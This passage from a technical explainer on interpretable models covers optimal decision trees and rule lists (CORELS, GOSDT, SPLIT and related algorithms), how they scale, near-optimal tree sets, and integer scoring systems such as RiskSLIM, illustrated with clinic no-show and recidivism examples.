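A tree with four leaves can classify all six patients correctly. It first splits them by whether they booked more than 17.5 days ahead. Among those who did not, it predicts a miss for anyone under 35, and among those who did, it predicts a miss for anyone over 55. The cut at 17.5 days helps only because a different age threshold matters on each side of it. Bucketization removes this cut because it falls between two patients who attended, and every four-leaf tree built from the remaining thresholds misclassifies at least one patient.

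A newer compromise is to take the candidate thresholds from a black box. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a boosted model made of 40 one-question trees, which uses at most 40 thresholds, so the exact search can be restricted to those. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) notes that this gives up the guarantee of finding the best tree for the original numbers but keeps guarantees relative to the boosted model. This is a sensible use of a black box, since the final tree does not depend on anyone understanding the boosted model.

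### Weighing errors against size

Once the conditions are fixed, the algorithm looks for the model with the lowest score, which is the training error plus λ for each rule or leaf. With λ = 0.01, a three-rule list that misclassifies 34% of cases scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. An eight-rule list that misclassifies 31% scores 0.31 + 0.08 = 0.39, so the algorithm prefers the shorter list. The five extra rules reduce the error by three percentage points, or 0.6 points per rule, so the longer list would have the lower score only if λ were below 0.006.

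The penalty also limits which models can be optimal. Once the algorithm has found a list that scores 0.37, it can ignore lists of 37 rules or more, because their penalty alone is at least 0.37. Angelino and colleagues also proved that every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of the training cases. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and adds at most as many mistakes as the number of cases the rule classified correctly. With 7,000 training cases and λ = 0.01, each rule must therefore classify at least 70 cases correctly.

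The meaning of λ depends on how an algorithm measures a model's size. CORELS counts rules, excluding the final "else", whereas most tree algorithms count leaves. The clinic's model has size two as a list and four as a tree, so the same λ penalises the tree twice as much.

### Why greedy methods miss good trees

CART and C4.5, the two most widely used tree-building programs, do not minimise this score directly. They choose the first question that best separates the outcomes, then repeat the process within each branch, and finally cut back branches that seem unhelpful. CART usually measures separation by Gini impurity. If a fraction *p* of the cases in a group are misses, the impurity is

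$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

It is 0 when all the cases have the same outcome and 0.5 when they are evenly mixed. C4.5 uses a related measure based on information.

Suppose the clinic has 100 patients, 25 in each of four groups:

| | Booked 30 days ahead or less | Booked more than 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | All attended | All missed |
| 30 or over | All missed | All attended |

Half of the patients missed their appointments, so the impurity is 0.5. If CART splits them by age alone or by booking time alone, half of each group missed, and the impurity is still 0.5. Splitting by both gives a perfect tree with four leaves, but a greedy program may stop before finding it because neither split seems to help on its own. Or it may split on an irrelevant feature that happens to lower the impurity slightly in this data, such as whether the patient was born in an even month. It will never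 go back to remove that split.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a less symmetrical example with 20 invented Titanic passengers, described by age and by whether their fare was high or low. Seven survived, which gives an impurity of 0.455. The survivors were the youngest and oldest of the low-fare passengers and the middle-aged high-fare passengers. Splitting by fare lowers the impurity by less than 0.001, while splitting at age 18.5 lowers it by 0.080, so CART starts with age. With at most three questions in a row, its tree classifies 85% of the passengers correctly. The optimal tree of the same depth starts with fare and classifies all 20 correctly. An algorithm that looked one extra step ahead reached 90%.

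Marton designed the data to make the methods perform differently and assigned survival partly at random. The perfect tree therefore fits both real patterns and random noise, and it would probably do much worse on new passengers. The example shows how well the methods search for a tree but gives little evidence of how well the trees predict.

Rudin and colleagues compared CART with GOSDT, an exact algorithm, on test data from the classic Monk 2 problem. In this artificial dataset, a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value, so no single attribute predicts the class well.

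| | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.1% | 73.2% |

The optimal tree is smaller and more accurate. But Monk 2 is unusually hard for greedy methods, and the average gap in accuracy across datasets is only one or two percentage points, according to the studies that Babbar and colleagues cite. The rule that generates the data, "exactly two of six", is simple, but a tree has to be large to express it, and the optimal tree still gets more than a quarter of the test cases wrong.

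Exact search also helps when a small tree performs badly, because the analyst then knows that the search is not the cause. With a greedy program, the search may well be the cause. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

### How CORELS searches

CORELS starts with candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". It can leave out any that fit less than a fraction λ of the training cases, since no optimal list could use them. Angelino and colleagues designed it for about 1,000 candidates and lists of up to ten rules. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists of that size, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without evaluating each one.

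It builds lists from the top. A partial list contains the first few rules, and each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it covers, meaning those who fit it and no earlier rule. The remaining people go to the "else" at the end. If the algorithm adds more rules, they can only affect these remaining people, so any mistakes the first rules made will stay. This gives a lower bound on the score of every list that begins with the same rules:

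$$\text{lower bound} = \text{error among people already covered} + \lambda \times \text{rules so far}$$

The method, called branch and bound, branches by adding a rule to a partial list. It discards a branch when the bound proves that no list in it can beat the best complete list found so far.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in the training data, λ is 0.01 and the best list so far scores 0.37. The algorithm reaches a partial list with two rules that cover 800 people and misclassify 340 of them. The lower bound is 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36. The "else" covers the other 200 people and misclassifies 60, so as a complete list it scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42. Even if more rules classified all 200 remaining people perfectly, the list would still make 340 mistakes and have at least three rules, so it would score at least 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, which is no better than the current best. The algorithm can therefore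 discard every list that begins with these two rules. With 100 candidate conditions, one addition and one comparison eliminate 922,180 lists of three to five rules.

The bound becomes tighter if some people have identical features but different outcomes. Suppose the two rules had made only 320 mistakes. The same calculation would give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35, and the algorithm would have to continue. But if 50 of the uncovered people have identical features, and 30 were arrested and 20 were not, any list must make the same prediction for all 50 and get at least 20 wrong. This adds 0.02, which raises the bound to 0.37 and lets the algorithm discard the branch.

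The algorithm also saves work when two partial lists leave the same people to classify. A list that begins with condition A and then B covers the same people as one that begins with B and then A. The order can change which of them each rule covers, and therefore what each rule predicts and how many mistakes the two rules make together. But the best way to continue is the same for both lists, so the algorithm needs to keep only the one with fewer mistakes. Angelino and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 conditions and ten rules, this reduces the maximum number of partial lists by a factor of about 360,000. They proved that the argument holds for any two partial lists that cover the same people, even with different conditions, but their program applies it only to reorderings.

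The remaining work consists mostly of counting people, which CORELS does with bit vectors. A bit vector is a row of zeros and ones with one digit for each person. To add a rule, the program combines two such rows and keeps a 1 only where both have one. With eight people, this looks as follows:

| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Not yet covered | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Fits the new condition | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 |
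| Covered by the new rule | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 |
| Arrested | 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Covered and arrested | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The rule covers three people, two of whom were arrested, so it predicts an arrest and makes one mistake. A processor handles many of these digits in a single operation. The program also stores each partial list's bound, so when it adds a rule, it only has to add λ and the new rule's mistakes to that bound.

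The algorithm keeps a queue of partial lists that might still lead to something better. It can take them in any order, but Angelino and colleagues found that taking the list with the lowest bound first was usually faster than working through all the short lists first. Starting from a good list, perhaps one found by a greedy program, also helps, because a lower best score lets the algorithm eliminate more branches.

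When the queue is empty, the algorithm has either evaluated or ruled out every possible list, so the best one it found is optimal, which is what "certifiably" means in its name. Rudin reports that the whole search took less than a minute on the Florida data. The certificate applies only to the score on the training data, for the chosen λ and conditions. It doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new people, although short lists tend to perform about as well on new cases as on the training data.

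### From lists to trees

Trees are harder to optimise than lists because both sides of every question can keep branching. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) adapted the CORELS approach to trees in an algorithm called OSDT. It fixes some leaves of a partial tree and allows the others to split. Mistakes in the fixed leaves cannot disappear, so they set a lower bound on the error of any tree grown from it, as the first rules of a list do. OSDT can build trees of any shape, and it penalises each leaf, so it never adds a question whose two answers lead to the same prediction. Some earlier exact methods did add such questions when they had to fill out a tree of fixed depth.

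GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues developed from OSDT, relies more on dynamic programming, a technique that divides a problem into smaller ones and solves each only once. After the first question has divided the training cases into two groups, the best tree for one group does not depend on what happens in the other. If *s* is a group of cases, the lowest possible score for it is therefore

$$R^*(s) = \min\Big\{\lambda + \text{err}(s),\;\; \min_j \big[R^*(s_j^{\text{yes}}) + R^*(s_j^{\text{no}})\big]\Big\}$$

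The first option is to make the group a leaf, which gives a score of λ plus err(*s*). Here err(*s*) is the number of mistakes made by predicting the group's more common outcome, divided by the total number of training cases. The second option is to ask the question *j* whose two branches have the lowest combined score.

Solving every group completely would take too long, so GOSDT keeps an upper and a lower bound on each group's score. Suppose a group contains 200 of 1,000 people, 60 of whom were arrested, and λ is 0.01. As a single leaf, its score would be 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07, so its best score is at most 0.07. Its best score is also at least 0.02, because any tree that splits the group has at least two leaves.

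Now suppose that a question about prior offences divides these people into 150 with 15 arrests and 50 with 45 arrests. If both branches stop there, their objective values are 0.025 and 0.015, which add up to 0.04. The upper bound for the group falls from 0.07 to 0.04. If the algorithm has already calculated that the two branches of a question about age must have a combined objective value of at least 0.045, it can drop that question without finding the best tree for either branch. GOSDT passes such improvements up the tree immediately so that it can eliminate other possibilities as early as possible.

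GOSDT also identifies each group by the people in it rather than by the conditions that selected them. "Under 25" followed by "more than three prior offences" selects the same people as those conditions in reverse order, and entirely different conditions sometimes select the same people too. GOSDT stores each group as a bit vector, so it can look the group up and reuse any earlier result. Lin and colleagues point out that DL8.5, an earlier algorithm that identifies groups by their conditions, can solve the same problem several times. The difference matters most when there are many thresholds. Splitting at age 25 produces nearly the same groups as splitting at 26, and after a few more conditions, many of the resulting groups are identical.

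The search ends when the upper and lower bounds for the whole dataset meet. If the user stops it earlier, GOSDT reports the optimality gap. For example, if the best tree so far scores 0.29 and the lower bound is 0.27, no tree can improve on it by more than 0.02, which the user may well consider close enough.

GOSDT can also optimise measures other than accuracy. If only 3% of patients miss their appointments, a model that always predicts attendance is 97% accurate but useless. The clinic could instead optimise balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among patients who missed their appointments and the accuracy among those who came. A model that always predicts attendance would score only 50% on this measure.

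### Extra constraints and short reasons

People who use a rule list often want more than a small number of rules. In a falling rule list, the estimated risk must fall from each rule to the next, so that the people most in need of attention come first. A falling list for the clinic might look like this:

| Rule | Patients who miss |
|---|---|
| IF two or more missed appointments last year | 62% |
| ELSE IF under 30 and booked more than 30 days ahead | 41% |
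| ELSE IF not confirmed by phone | 18% |
| ELSE | 6% |

If the receptionist has time for only a few reminder calls, they can start at the top of the list and stop when time runs out. Rudin gives the example of a list that predicts which patients will die. It takes only a few conditions to identify someone at high risk and more to sort patients into the different low-risk groups, so the most urgent decisions have the shortest explanations.

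The constraint excludes many lists, but it makes the search harder. Some of CORELS's shortcuts depend on comparing the score before and after deleting a rule, which may not be possible in a falling list. If the clinic deletes the first rule, patients who often miss appointments move to later rules, and those who confirmed by phone may end up in the final "else". Its 6% could then rise above the rate of the rule before it, and the shorter list would no longer be a valid falling list. Angelino and colleagues say that even the basic requirement that each rule cover a minimum number of people no longer holds.

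Other constraints are fairness requirements, as in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, which builds on CORELS. Greedy programs have difficulty meeting any requirement on the whole model, because they choose one question at a time and cannot check in advance whether the finished tree will comply.

A rule set can give a short reason for an individual decision even when the whole model is long. The lender in the previous section, for example, needed to show a rejected applicant only one rule. But an applicant is approved because none of the rules fitted, so if there are 300 rules, the full reason for an approval is 300 conditions long. A lender that had to justify both approvals and rejections would gain little from this arrangement.

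A long rule list does not offer the same advantage if its rules make different predictions. The fortieth rule applies to a person only if the first 39 did not, and some of those might have led to the opposite decision, so a complete explanation has to include all 39. This is one reason to prefer a rule set when the model has to be large and people mainly ask about one of the two outcomes.

### How failure shows

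An exact algorithm can return a bad model with a valid certificate, since the certificate shows only that the model is optimal for the problem the analyst posed. The most common mistake is probably a poor choice of λ. If λ is too large, the model has very few rules and makes many mistakes on both training and test data. With λ = 0.05, no group that makes up less than 5% of the training data can have a rule of its own, however predictable its members are. A clinic where 4% of patients depend on a hospital bus might never find out that these patients all miss their appointments when the bus is cancelled. If λ is too small, the list grows long and does much better on training data than on test data. The search also slows down, because a small penalty raises the lower bounds less and so eliminates fewer branches.

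Poor thresholds are harder to notice, because the algorithm still reports an optimal model. One warning sign is that boosted trees trained on the original numbers do clearly better than the best small tree. The analyst can then add finer thresholds, or take thresholds from the boosted model, and run the search again. If the score improves, the thresholds were at fault. Otherwise, the analyst can try a smaller λ, and if that fails too, the problem may need a different form of model.

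When a search runs out of time or memory, it still returns the best model it has found. This may look no different from a proven optimum, so the user has to check the gap between the model's score and the lowest bound still in the queue. Suppose CORELS stops with a best score of 0.37 and a lowest bound of 0.22. A list with a score as low as 0.22 might exist, and the user knows little more than after running a greedy program. A gap of 0.005, by contrast, would be smaller than the penalty for a single rule at λ = 0.01. A model with a large gap can still be optimal, because the algorithm may have found it early and spent the rest of its time trying to prove that no list was better.

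## Larger data and deeper trees: how far logical models scale

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for optimal decision trees at thousands of cases and tens of binary features, which took the best algorithms about ten minutes. Their "lofty goal" was to optimise a tree fully in the time CART takes to build a greedy one. Algorithms can now prove that a shallow tree is optimal on hundreds of thousands of cases. They can also build deeper trees on tens of millions of cases, but cannot prove that those trees are optimal.

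### Why the search grows so fast

The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. A full tree contains 3 questions at depth two, 7 at depth three and 31 at depth five. Heredia Galleguillos, Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, give an upper limit on the number of different trees of depth *D* for *n* cases and *P* numeric features:

$$N \le P^{q}\times(n-1)\times\left(\tfrac{n}{2}-1\right)^{2}\times\left(\tfrac{n}{4}-1\right)^{4}\times\cdots$$

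The first factor counts the ways to assign a feature to each of the *q* questions in a full tree. The others, one for each of the *D* levels, count the possible thresholds, since a group of *m* cases has at most *m* − 1 places to cut. Fractions such as *n*/4 are rounded down. For a small dataset on concrete, with 1,030 samples and 8 features, the limit at depth two is 8³ × 1,029 × 514², or about 139 billion trees. At depth three, it is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Doubling the number of features multiplies the limit by 8 at depth two, by 128 at depth three and by more than two billion at depth five.

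Dynamic programming avoids most of this work because it solves each group of cases once, however many trees contain that group. But the number of groups also grows quickly. For each binary feature, a group can require a "yes", require a "no", or ignore the feature, so *p* features define up to 3ᵖ groups. That is 3.5 billion for 20 features, and each new feature triples it. Limiting the tree's depth greatly reduces the number. With 50 features and at most five questions, the bottom level has about 68 million groups. If the features are binary, adding cases requires much less extra computation than adding features, because the program only has to count more cases.

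Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. If an algorithm could always find one in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, similarly fast algorithms would exist for thousands of other hard problems. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

### Less work for each group

Caching stores the solution for a group and reuses it. Five conditions can come in 120 orders, so the 68 million groups above correspond to about 8 billion sequences of questions. DL8.5, an algorithm from 2020, combined caching with branch and bound.

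According to *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026), MurTree, published in 2022, added a fast solver for the last two levels of the tree. Such a solver can work out the errors in every leaf from a few counts. Suppose 30 patients in a group missed their appointments, of whom 18 were under 30, 20 had booked far ahead, and 15 fitted both descriptions. By subtraction, 3 were under 30 but booked at short notice, 5 were older and booked far ahead, and 7 were neither. The same subtraction for the patients who attended gives the errors in each leaf. With 50 features, the program needs counts for only 1,225 pairs of features, whereas there are 120,050 ways to arrange three questions in two levels. This matters because most groups lie near the bottom of the tree.

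*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* takes thresholds from a boosted model, as described earlier, and also uses that model to guess lower bounds, which can speed up the search. Suppose a group contains 200 of 1,000 cases, λ is 0.01, and the boosted model misclassifies 30 of the 200. The algorithm assumes that no small tree will make fewer mistakes there, so it sets the lower bound at 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 instead of the usual 0.02. It can then discard many more branches, but the search may miss the best solution if a small tree would have beaten the boosted model on this group.

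Babbar and colleagues tested how much guessing thresholds hurts performance, using 2,000 random cases from each of four datasets. Keeping every possible threshold produced about 3,000 to 5,000 binary features per dataset, while guessing produced 40 to 60. Guessing hardly changed the training scores of their own algorithms and made the searches orders of magnitude faster.

### Numeric features without fixed thresholds

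Some newer algorithms choose the thresholds during the search. They use the fact that moving a threshold past one patient changes the lowest possible number of mistakes by at most one. Suppose the best tree that starts by splitting at age 40 makes 120 mistakes, and the best tree found so far makes 100. If 20 or fewer patients lie between age 40 and another age threshold, a tree that starts with that threshold must make at least 100 mistakes, so the algorithm can skip all such thresholds after a single subtraction. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues knew of nobody who used such bounds for numeric features, because checking them repeatedly took too long.

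Quant-BnB (2022) tries thresholds at selected quantiles, which divide the cases into equal parts, and uses the results to rule out ranges between them. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that Quant-BnB does not get beyond depth three. ConTree (2025) tries the middle of each range first, skips neighbouring thresholds where it can, and has its own solver for the last two levels. It can find optimal trees of depth four on medium-sized datasets in a reasonable time.

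There has been similar progress on regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. RS-ORT, the algorithm of Heredia Galleguillos and colleagues, searches only over the features, thresholds and leaf values, so the number of choices it branches on does not grow with the number of cases. It took four hours on a dataset with two million cases and numeric features. Its developers call the resulting tree globally optimal but report optimality gaps "below 0.1", and any gap above zero means a better tree may exist.

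### Good trees before the search ends

An exact search that runs out of time may return a worse tree than a greedy program. ConTree, for example, finishes the left side of a tree before it starts on the right, so an interrupted search can leave the left side detailed and the right almost empty. Kiossou and colleagues therefore developed CA-ConTree, an "anytime" algorithm, which finds a good tree early and keeps improving it.

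CA-ConTree ranks the features and thresholds at each question by Gini impurity. Its first pass takes the top-ranked choice at every level except the last two, which it solves exactly. Later passes allow one departure from the feature ranking, then one from the threshold ranking, then two in any combination. With enough time, it covers every tree. After ten minutes on each of 16 datasets, its trees of depth five averaged about 90% test accuracy, compared with 89% for the greedy program C4.5 and 88% for ConTree. On one dataset of telescope readings, ConTree reached 73%, C4.5 82% and CA-ConTree 85%. At depth six, CA-ConTree beat C4.5 on nine datasets, tied on one and lost on six.

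It is hard to tell whether a new algorithm's gains come from its search order or from better programming. GOSDT's developers credited its speed partly to exploring the most promising groups first, but later programs that worked through one branch at a time were faster and used less memory. To make a fair comparison, van der Linden and colleagues built 18 search orders into a single program. With the best order, the program found good classification trees sooner than existing methods did and cut the running time for regression trees by a factor of more than ten.

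### SPLIT: exact at the top, greedy below

Babbar and colleagues started from an observation about near-optimal trees. The closer a question is to the leaves, the more likely it is to be the one a greedy program would have chosen. A poor first question also affects every case, while a poor last question affects only a few. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore spends most of its effort near the root. With a depth limit of five and a "lookahead" of two, it works as follows:

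1. It considers all combinations of questions for the first two levels, using bounds to discard those that cannot win.
2. For each combination, a greedy program completes the tree with up to three more levels. It adds a question only if the gain in accuracy exceeds λ.
3. SPLIT keeps the combination whose completed tree has the lowest score.
4. It then removes the greedy parts and uses GOSDT to find the best subtree of up to three levels for each remaining group.

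Suppose the lookahead is one, λ is 0.005, and the clinic is choosing between two first questions. If the tree starts with phone confirmation, the greedy program finishes with six leaves and 15% errors, for a score of 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. If it starts with missed appointments, the program finishes with seven leaves and 13% errors, for a score of 0.13 + 0.035 = 0.165. SPLIT chooses missed appointments, even if phone confirmation separated the patients better at first. In step 4, GOSDT might find subtrees that make the same number of errors with one fewer leaf, which would lower the score to 0.16.

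SPLIT has to adjust λ in step 4 because GOSDT measures errors as a share of the cases it receives. If GOSDT receives 200 of 1,000 cases, one mistake counts as 1/200 instead of 1/1,000. SPLIT therefore multiplies λ by five, so that the penalty for a leaf still equals the penalty for the same number of mistakes.

With *k* binary features, the running time of both stages grows as *k*³ in this example, compared with *k*⁵ for a full search. For 100 features, that is roughly 10,000 times faster, ignoring constants. Babbar and colleagues proved that the fastest lookahead for a tree of depth *d* is (*d* − 1)/2, which is two for a depth of five. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead only one level, fixes the first question, and then repeats this on each branch. Its running time grows as *nk*²*d*², where *n* is the number of cases.

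One test used hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with 17,379 cases and 99 binary features. For fairly detailed trees, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about 1, with similar scores on test data. When λ was large and the best tree was tiny, all three finished in about a second, and SPLIT was sometimes the slowest. The paper gives a lookahead of two for its experiments, but an appendix lists a lookahead of one for the comparison with other algorithms.

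SPLIT cannot certify that no better tree exists, because its first questions are optimal only if a greedy program completes the tree. If the remaining patients follow the pattern from the previous section, in which age and booking time predict a miss only in combination, the greedy program may fail to separate them. SPLIT may then reject first questions that lead to the best tree, and step 4 cannot recover them. However, Babbar and colleagues proved that SPLIT's training score is never worse than an ordinary greedy program's with the same limits. On datasets reduced to 20 to 25 features, even LicketySPLIT could come within about 0.001 of the best possible score.

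### Depth eight on 60 million cases

*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, September 2026) applies a similar idea to much deeper trees. The method starts with a tree built by CART and searches for a better first question, using CART to complete the tree below each candidate. It then moves down to the next question and optimises the subtree below it in the same way, until it reaches subtrees of depth two. A new subtree replaces the old one only if it makes fewer training errors, so the final tree never makes more training errors than the original.

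At depth eight, they obtained these results:

| Dataset | Cases | Test accuracy, CART | Test accuracy, new method | Training time, CART | Training time, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avila (handwriting) | 10,430 | 74.87% | 91.53% | 0.05 s | 14 s |
| SUSY (particle physics) | 5,000,000 | 78.34% | 78.89% | 76 s | 81,290 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 11,000,000 | 69.40% | 70.05% | 216 s | 78,370 s |
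| WESAD (wearable sensors) | 60,807,600 | 80.26% | 85.38% | 293 s | 7,977 s |

The gains vary widely. On HIGGS, almost 22 hours of computing improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. For the three largest datasets, Zou and colleagues used a lighter version that can work on samples of the data and stop the search early. They guarantee an optimal tree only at depth two, where CART chooses only one question on each side and can try every option.

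Deeper trees also overfit small datasets. Across 51 datasets with fewer than 10,000 cases, the new method's trees of depth eight averaged 98.55% accuracy in training but only 84.10% in testing, slightly below CART's 85.20%. A tree of this depth can also have 256 leaves. A person can follow the eight questions behind one prediction, but could hardly grasp the whole model. For Rudin's purposes, the faster searches are therefore more useful for handling more cases and features than for adding levels.

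### How much accuracy the exact search gains

The average gain of one to two percentage points comes from studies that favour optimal trees, and the gain reached ten points on some datasets. Other researchers have found that CART does better, and some have doubted whether the trees described as optimal really are.

Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 109 real datasets in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* and attributed the conflict mainly to the depth limit. When both trees have the same depth limit, the optimal one is usually more accurate. Without a size limit, CART may match or exceed the optimal tree's accuracy, but it needs many more leaves. They concluded that optimal trees are valuable mainly because they are compact.

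Van der Linden and colleagues also found that the differences between greedy and optimal trees increased as the data grew, contrary to the common expectation that they would shrink. With a fixed depth, CART did not find the optimal tree even with more data, and without a depth limit its trees never became as small as the optimal ones. Optimal trees are also commonly expected to overfit more, since they fit the training data as closely as possible, but they overfit less than greedy trees, provided the analyst tunes their size on held-out data. Earlier critics had often tuned only the greedy trees.

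A later test was much less favourable to SPLIT. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tuned several methods on 21 datasets with a depth limit of four. CART had a mean balanced accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 79.0% for SPLIT. SPLIT's trees were smaller, with 6.1 leaves on average against 10.3, but took an average of 465 seconds to fit, compared with 0.4 for CART. Most of SPLIT's average comes from one dataset, which took almost two and a half hours.

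Most of the difference in accuracy comes from three datasets, on credit risk, bank marketing and income. On the other 18, the two methods differ by about half a point on average. A likely reason is that SPLIT normally minimises the total number of mistakes, whereas balanced accuracy gives both outcomes equal weight even if one is rare. Park and colleagues also took SPLIT's thresholds from quantiles rather than from a boosted model. Their results still show that a more thorough search does not guarantee a better tree when the analyst's measure of success differs from the one the algorithm optimises.

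### Listing the near-best trees

An exact search normally returns one tree, although many others may be almost as good. TreeFARMS, an algorithm from 2022, builds on GOSDT to find all of these trees, known as the Rashomon set. If the best tree scores 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, TreeFARMS can discard a branch only when its lower bound exceeds 0.21. It also has to store far more trees. This takes so much time and memory that analysts usually limit the depth and the number of features first.

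RESPLIT, which Babbar and colleagues built from SPLIT, finds an approximate version of the set. It first collects many good combinations of questions for the top of the tree, judging each by its greedy completion. It then runs TreeFARMS on the groups below them to list the good ways of finishing each tree. The following results are for trees of depth five, with a lookahead of three and a margin of 0.01:

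| Dataset | Time, TreeFARMS | Time, RESPLIT | RESPLIT trees within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 152 s | 18 s | 27 of 27 |
| Spambase | 2,659 s | 154 s | 850 of 1,422 |
| Netherlands | 4,255 s | 216 s | 102 of 112 |
| HELOC | 5,564 s | 337 s | 528 of 542 |
| HIV | 9,273 s | 388 s | 243 of 460 |
| Bike | 14,330 s | 194 s | 370 of 380 |

The times cover ten resampled versions of each dataset. On the HIV data, only 53% of RESPLIT's trees were within the margin, but 98% were within a margin 0.01 wider. These figures measure precision, the share of the listed trees that belong in the set, but not how many good trees RESPLIT missed.

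Such lists are relevant to the old complaint that trees are unstable. Rudin sees having many good trees as an advantage because experts can choose among them. She and her colleagues produce many models, let experts pick one, and use the experts' reasons to refine their definition of interpretability. For example, a clinic manager might reject a tree that starts with phone confirmation because receptionists often forget to record the calls. An expert could read all 27 of the COMPAS trees in the table, but would need to filter the 1,422 for Spambase first, perhaps by size or features used.

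Instability is a defect for a researcher who wants to know which features matter, because one tree may rely on age while an equally good one relies on prior offences. Instead of relying on a single tree, the researcher can measure each feature's importance across the whole set of good trees. Babbar and colleagues found that RESPLIT's importance estimates had a correlation of at least 0.93 with those from the full set on all six datasets.

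Averaging does not help someone whose case depends on a single tree. Two trees that each misclassify 14% of defendants can disagree about as many as 28% of them, if they never misclassify the same person. A list of near-best trees lets a court find the defendants the trees disagree about before it adopts a model, but someone still has to choose a tree. An expert who is free to pick the clearest tree could also pick one that disadvantages a particular group, so the reasons for the choice need as much scrutiny as the tree.

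## Building a scoring system from weighted features

A scoring system, unlike a tree, checks every condition in every case and adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each one that holds. Because the points are whole numbers, people can work out the result by hand, but good whole numbers are harder for a computer to find than good decimals.

### Linear, additive and scoring models

Rudin and colleagues place scoring systems in a nested family of models. The broadest is the generalised additive model, which has one curve for each feature and adds up their heights. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum usually gives the logarithm of the odds:

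$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here *P* is the predicted probability and *P*/(1 − *P*) is the odds, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The intercept *b*₀ is a constant that sets the starting level, and *f*₁ is the curve for the first feature, *x*₁. An additive model is simpler and uses the sum itself as the prediction, for example the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line, so *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is *b*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, where *b*ⱼ is the feature's coefficient. A scoring system is a linear model with small whole-number coefficients, most of them zero.

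The features are usually yes-or-no conditions, so the points from several conditions on the same quantity form a step function. If every condition on arrests sets a minimum, such as "at least two arrests" and "at least five arrests", and each adds points, the predicted risk can never fall as the number of arrests rises.

The linear form makes "what if" questions easy to answer. Rudin and colleagues compare points of 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 with points of 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. With the first set, a patient who develops a condition worth 4 points can see that losing two conditions worth 2 points each would cancel it out. Most people would want a calculator to work out the same kind of trade-off with the second set.

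The drawback, as the clinic's example of age and booking time showed, is that the analyst must usually add a separate line by hand for an interaction between features.

### A five-line recidivism score

Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
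| Any prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A second table converts the total into a probability:

| Score | Risk of arrest |
|---|---|
| −1 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 95.3% |

Anna and Paul are invented examples, and neither has an arrest under a local ordinance. Anna is 23 and has three prior arrests, so she gets one point for arrests and one for age. Her score is 2 and her risk is 73.1%. Paul is 45 and has six prior arrests. He gets two points for arrests and loses one for age, so his score is 1 and his risk is 50%. If Anna were released after her 25th birthday, her score would also be 1.

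The second table contains no extra information, because every entry follows from one formula:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(1 - \text{score})}$$

For Anna, this is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 1/1.368 = 0.731. For Paul, it is 1/(1 + *e*⁰) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Both exponents take into account an intercept of −1, which the model adds to everyone's points.

The formula also fixes the value of a point. The odds are exp(score − 1), so each extra point multiplies them by *e*, or about 2.7. This is a large step compared with those in CHADS₂, a stroke-risk score used by doctors, whose conditions and points were chosen by a panel of experts. The risk it estimates rises from 1.9% at 0 points to 18.2% at 6, or by roughly half with each point. With whole-number coefficients, the formula above cannot give a condition such a small effect.

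### What the algorithm minimises

The recidivism score came from RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, designed for this task. It looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i\,(b_0+\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j x_{ij})\big)\Big) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[b_j \neq 0]$$

$$\text{where each } b_j \text{ is a whole number from } -10 \text{ to } 10$$

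The label *y*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* was arrested and −1 if not, and *x*ᵢⱼ is that person's value for feature *j*. The intercept *b*₀ is also a whole number, but it has no penalty. Rudin's 2019 paper omits the label and the intercept from the formula, but the label is essential because the loss has to depend on whether the person was arrested.

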